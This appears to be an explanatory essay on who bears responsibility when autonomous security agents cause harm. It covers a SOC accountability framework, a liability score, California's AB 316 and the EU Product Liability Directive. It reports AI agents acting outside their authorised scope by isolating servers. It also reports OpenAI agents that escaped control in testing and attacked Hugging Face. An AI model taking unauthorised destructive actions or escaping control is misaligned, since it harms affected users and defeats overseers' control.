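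The analyst who approves the isolation of APP-7 after four seconds is in a crumple zone. The analyst did approve it, but whoever let the agent act without a current calendar had more control over the outcome. An approval gate can make this worse, because an employer that expects blame has a reason to keep an approver who can't really decide anything. A forum should therefore ask what the analyst could have seen and done before it considers the approval itself.

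### How SecODD divides responsibility

SecODD, the framework by Kang and colleagues, assigns each party a role, an authority, duties and evidence before anything goes wrong. The table gives shortened versions of three of their entries.

| Actor | Authority | Duties | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deploying organisation, through its SOC supervisor | Demand a human takeover, halt the agent, suspend its autonomy | Write the scope, ratify high-impact actions, rehearse override and rollback | Scope versions, approval logs, drill records |
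| AI vendor | Push safety updates, flag drift, withdraw playbooks | Validate the system, disclose known limits, deliver updates on time | Model and policy versions, test reports |
| Outside security contractor | Hold actions that await approval, trigger a report to the registry | Monitor as agreed, preserve data, help investigators | Escalation logs, incident statements |

After an incident, investigators look for the duty that someone failed to perform and the actor who could have prevented or detected the failure. In the migration case, Kang and colleagues fault the deployer for not connecting the agent to information about planned changes, the supplier for a detection feed that was too sensitive to drift, and the infrastructure provider over log delivery. Their analysis has no separate row for the analyst, which makes it harder to blame an analyst for failures they had little control over.

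Seven conditions together show that the deployer took due care:

1. It has declared a versioned scope and a list of forbidden actions.
2. People authorise high-impact actions beforehand and review them within a time limit.
3. Independent testers have attacked the system and watched it run without power to act.
4. A tamper-evident log records inputs, versions, commands and overrides.
5. The deployer installs safety-critical updates by the vendor's deadline.
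6. Staff rehearse overrides through several channels, and rollbacks, on a published schedule.
7. The deployer reports incidents to the competent registry after 24 hours, 72 hours and 30 days.

Kang and colleagues call this a "Mitigation Safe Harbor", but say that it gives no automatic legal immunity. It is a way of organising evidence. They also combine three findings into one measure of how strongly an incident points to the deployer:

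L = α[outside scope] + β(1 − P_int) + γ[due-care condition failed].

Each square bracket equals 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 if false. P_int is the intervention probability, the chance that a qualified person could have overridden the action in time. Kang and colleagues leave the weights to whoever sets policy, so the values α = 0.5, β = 0.3 and γ = 0.2 are only illustrative.

The agent in the migration case acted outside its authorised scope. With an intervention probability of 0.85 and no failed condition,

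L = 0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × (1 − 0.85) + 0.2 × 0 = 0.545.

If the SOC had also failed one of the seven conditions, L would be 0.745. Kang and colleagues state that L is not a damages formula, so neither figure means that the deployer should pay 54.5% or 74.5% of the loss. L also leaves out the other parties' shares. They have tried it only on two invented scenarios and say that the weights need calibrating against data from working SOCs.

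A more basic weakness of the formula is that the deployer writes the scope. If the manager had authorised the agent to isolate any server at any hour, the same outage would have fallen within the scope, and L would have dropped from 0.545 to 0.045. The seven conditions require a declared scope and tests within it, but none limits how broad the scope can be. L also ignores the size of the harm, and failing all seven conditions adds no more than failing one. The formula works better as a checklist for investigators than as a score, and they need to judge the scope before they ask whether the agent kept to it.

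### What the law does with the argument

Air Canada has already used a version of the responsibility gap as a legal defence. Its chatbot wrongly told a passenger that he could claim a bereavement fare after his flight. The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A Canadian tribunal rejected this argument and ordered the airline to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars.

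The California Senate's Office of Senate Floor Analyses, in *AB 316* (2025), cites that case and notes that no defendant had yet succeeded with such a defence. California banned the defence anyway through Civil Code section 1714.46, which AB 316 created. A defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system may not argue that the AI autonomously caused the harm, but can still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others. Late amendments clarified that such evidence is allowed, after business groups worried that courts would exclude any evidence about how an AI system behaved.

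Someone can be legally liable for harm even when the machine acted alone, but nobody is liable automatically. A SOC sued over a wrongly isolated server couldn't defend itself by saying that the agent made the decision. It could still argue that nobody could have foreseen an intruder deleting the calendar entry, or that the vendor's update caused the error. The customer would reply that the SOC knew any administrator could edit the calendar.

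US courts have handled self-driving cars in much the same way, treating them as objects and dividing blame among the driver, the company and others in the supply chain, according to *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025). *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (2026) suggests that responsibility could extend to AI agents themselves where it becomes impractical to trace. That might reward whoever made it impractical to trace, and an agent has no money to compensate anyone.

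### Strict liability in the EU

The EU is going further for some victims. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853*, the revised Product Liability Directive, applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including cloud services, as a product and AI providers as manufacturers. As Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026) explains, a claimant must prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but not that the manufacturer was at fault.

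Few outsiders could prove a defect in an AI agent, so the directive helps claimants. Once a claimant has presented enough evidence to make the claim plausible, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, with safeguards for trade secrets. The court presumes that the product was defective if the manufacturer doesn't comply, if the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of damage, or if it obviously malfunctioned in normal use. Where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a claimant may need to show only that a defect or causal link is likely. The manufacturer can rebut all these presumptions, but this is hard without good records.

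Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026) adds that a manufacturer is no less liable when a hacker exploits a vulnerability in its product. A court might count an agent's reaction to staged evidence as such a vulnerability, for example if the agent isolates servers whenever an intruder renames files, though no court has yet had to decide this.

The directive would not help much in the migration case, because only natural persons can claim, and only for certain kinds of damage, such as injury, damaged property and lost personal data. The company that lost revenue has to rely on its contract with the vendor, and software contracts commonly cap what a vendor owes. The patient who received the wrong drug because an agent had isolated the hospital's medication server could claim against the agent's vendor, but would have to show that the agent was defective. If every detector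 makes some mistakes, one mistaken isolation may not prove that the agent was less safe than people were entitled to expect.

A claim against the hospital, as deployer, would generally depend on national law. The European Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability in 2025 (Micallef Grimaud, *The EU's Approach To AI Liability*, 2026). National laws implementing the EU's product liability rules were late. Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reported on 4 December that Ireland had not yet published a draft law.

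### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over its agents' attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had written in August that capable agents can "take dangerous actions that no human directed". Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) reports that Bonta alleges the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI used a flawed environment, without proper oversight, to test models it knew to be dangerous. Both statements can be true. Nobody told the agents to attack Hugging Face, but OpenAI may have had good reason to expect some escape.

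California claims that OpenAI broke the Unfair Competition Law, partly through misleading statements about safety, and created a public nuisance. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026), the complaint alleges that OpenAI reported losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing. If that count is right, another loss of control is easier to foresee, though many of those cases may have been minor. The state wants court-ordered changes, surrender of profits and penalties of $2,500 per violation.

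In *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), OpenAI told the Associated Press that the suit singles it out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. This argument may help OpenAI show that it was no more careless than its competitors, but it also makes it harder to claim that the danger was unforeseeable. No court has ruled on any of these claims.

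### Would a safe harbour make systems safer?

A legal safe harbour protects a defendant who can show that it met certain conditions. Some US states already offer one for data breaches. Since 2018 Ohio has given businesses whose security programmes follow recognised standards a defence against certain lawsuits, and since 2021 Connecticut has spared such businesses punitive damages. A legislature could do the same for SOCs that meet something like Kang and colleagues' seven conditions.

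Supporters can argue that a SOC today doesn't know what a court will later call reasonable. With a published list, it would know what to pay for, and the security team could cite the list when asking for money to rehearse rollbacks. Legal protection could also make companies more willing to keep candid records. Without it, a lawyer might advise against recording that the change calendar is often out of date, because the note would help a claimant.

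The argument against the list is that companies will focus on satisfying it. Elish describes autopilot certification as partly a "liability shield" because it covered the software but not how pilots worked with it. A SOC could likewise hold all seven documents while its analysts approve requests without reading them. Attackers also change their methods faster than legislatures revise lists.

A full safe harbour can also remove the reason to take precautions it doesn't list. Suppose a better calendar connection costs €50,000 a year and cuts the yearly chance of a €5 million outage for customers from 4% to 2%. It prevents €100,000 of expected harm a year, so a SOC that has to compensate its customers should buy it. If a safe harbour shields the SOC from those claims and doesn't require the connection, the SOC saves €50,000 a year by not buying it, and its customers bear the extra risk.

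That objection is much weaker against a safe harbour that reduces fines and punitive damages but does not reduce compensation. The SOC in the example would still pay for the outage, so it would still buy the connection, and its records of careful work would still protect it from being treated as reckless. Connecticut's approach is closer to this than Ohio's. Evidence from either state is hard to interpret, because the businesses that qualify are probably those that already took security seriously.

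The conditions for a safe harbour also matter, because a company can buy a well-written scope declaration from a consultant but can't buy a successful rollback in a drill that an outside tester starts without warning at night. Requiring a SOC to pass such drills would reward it for something its customers need, whereas accepting a certificate that drills took place would mostly reward the consultant.
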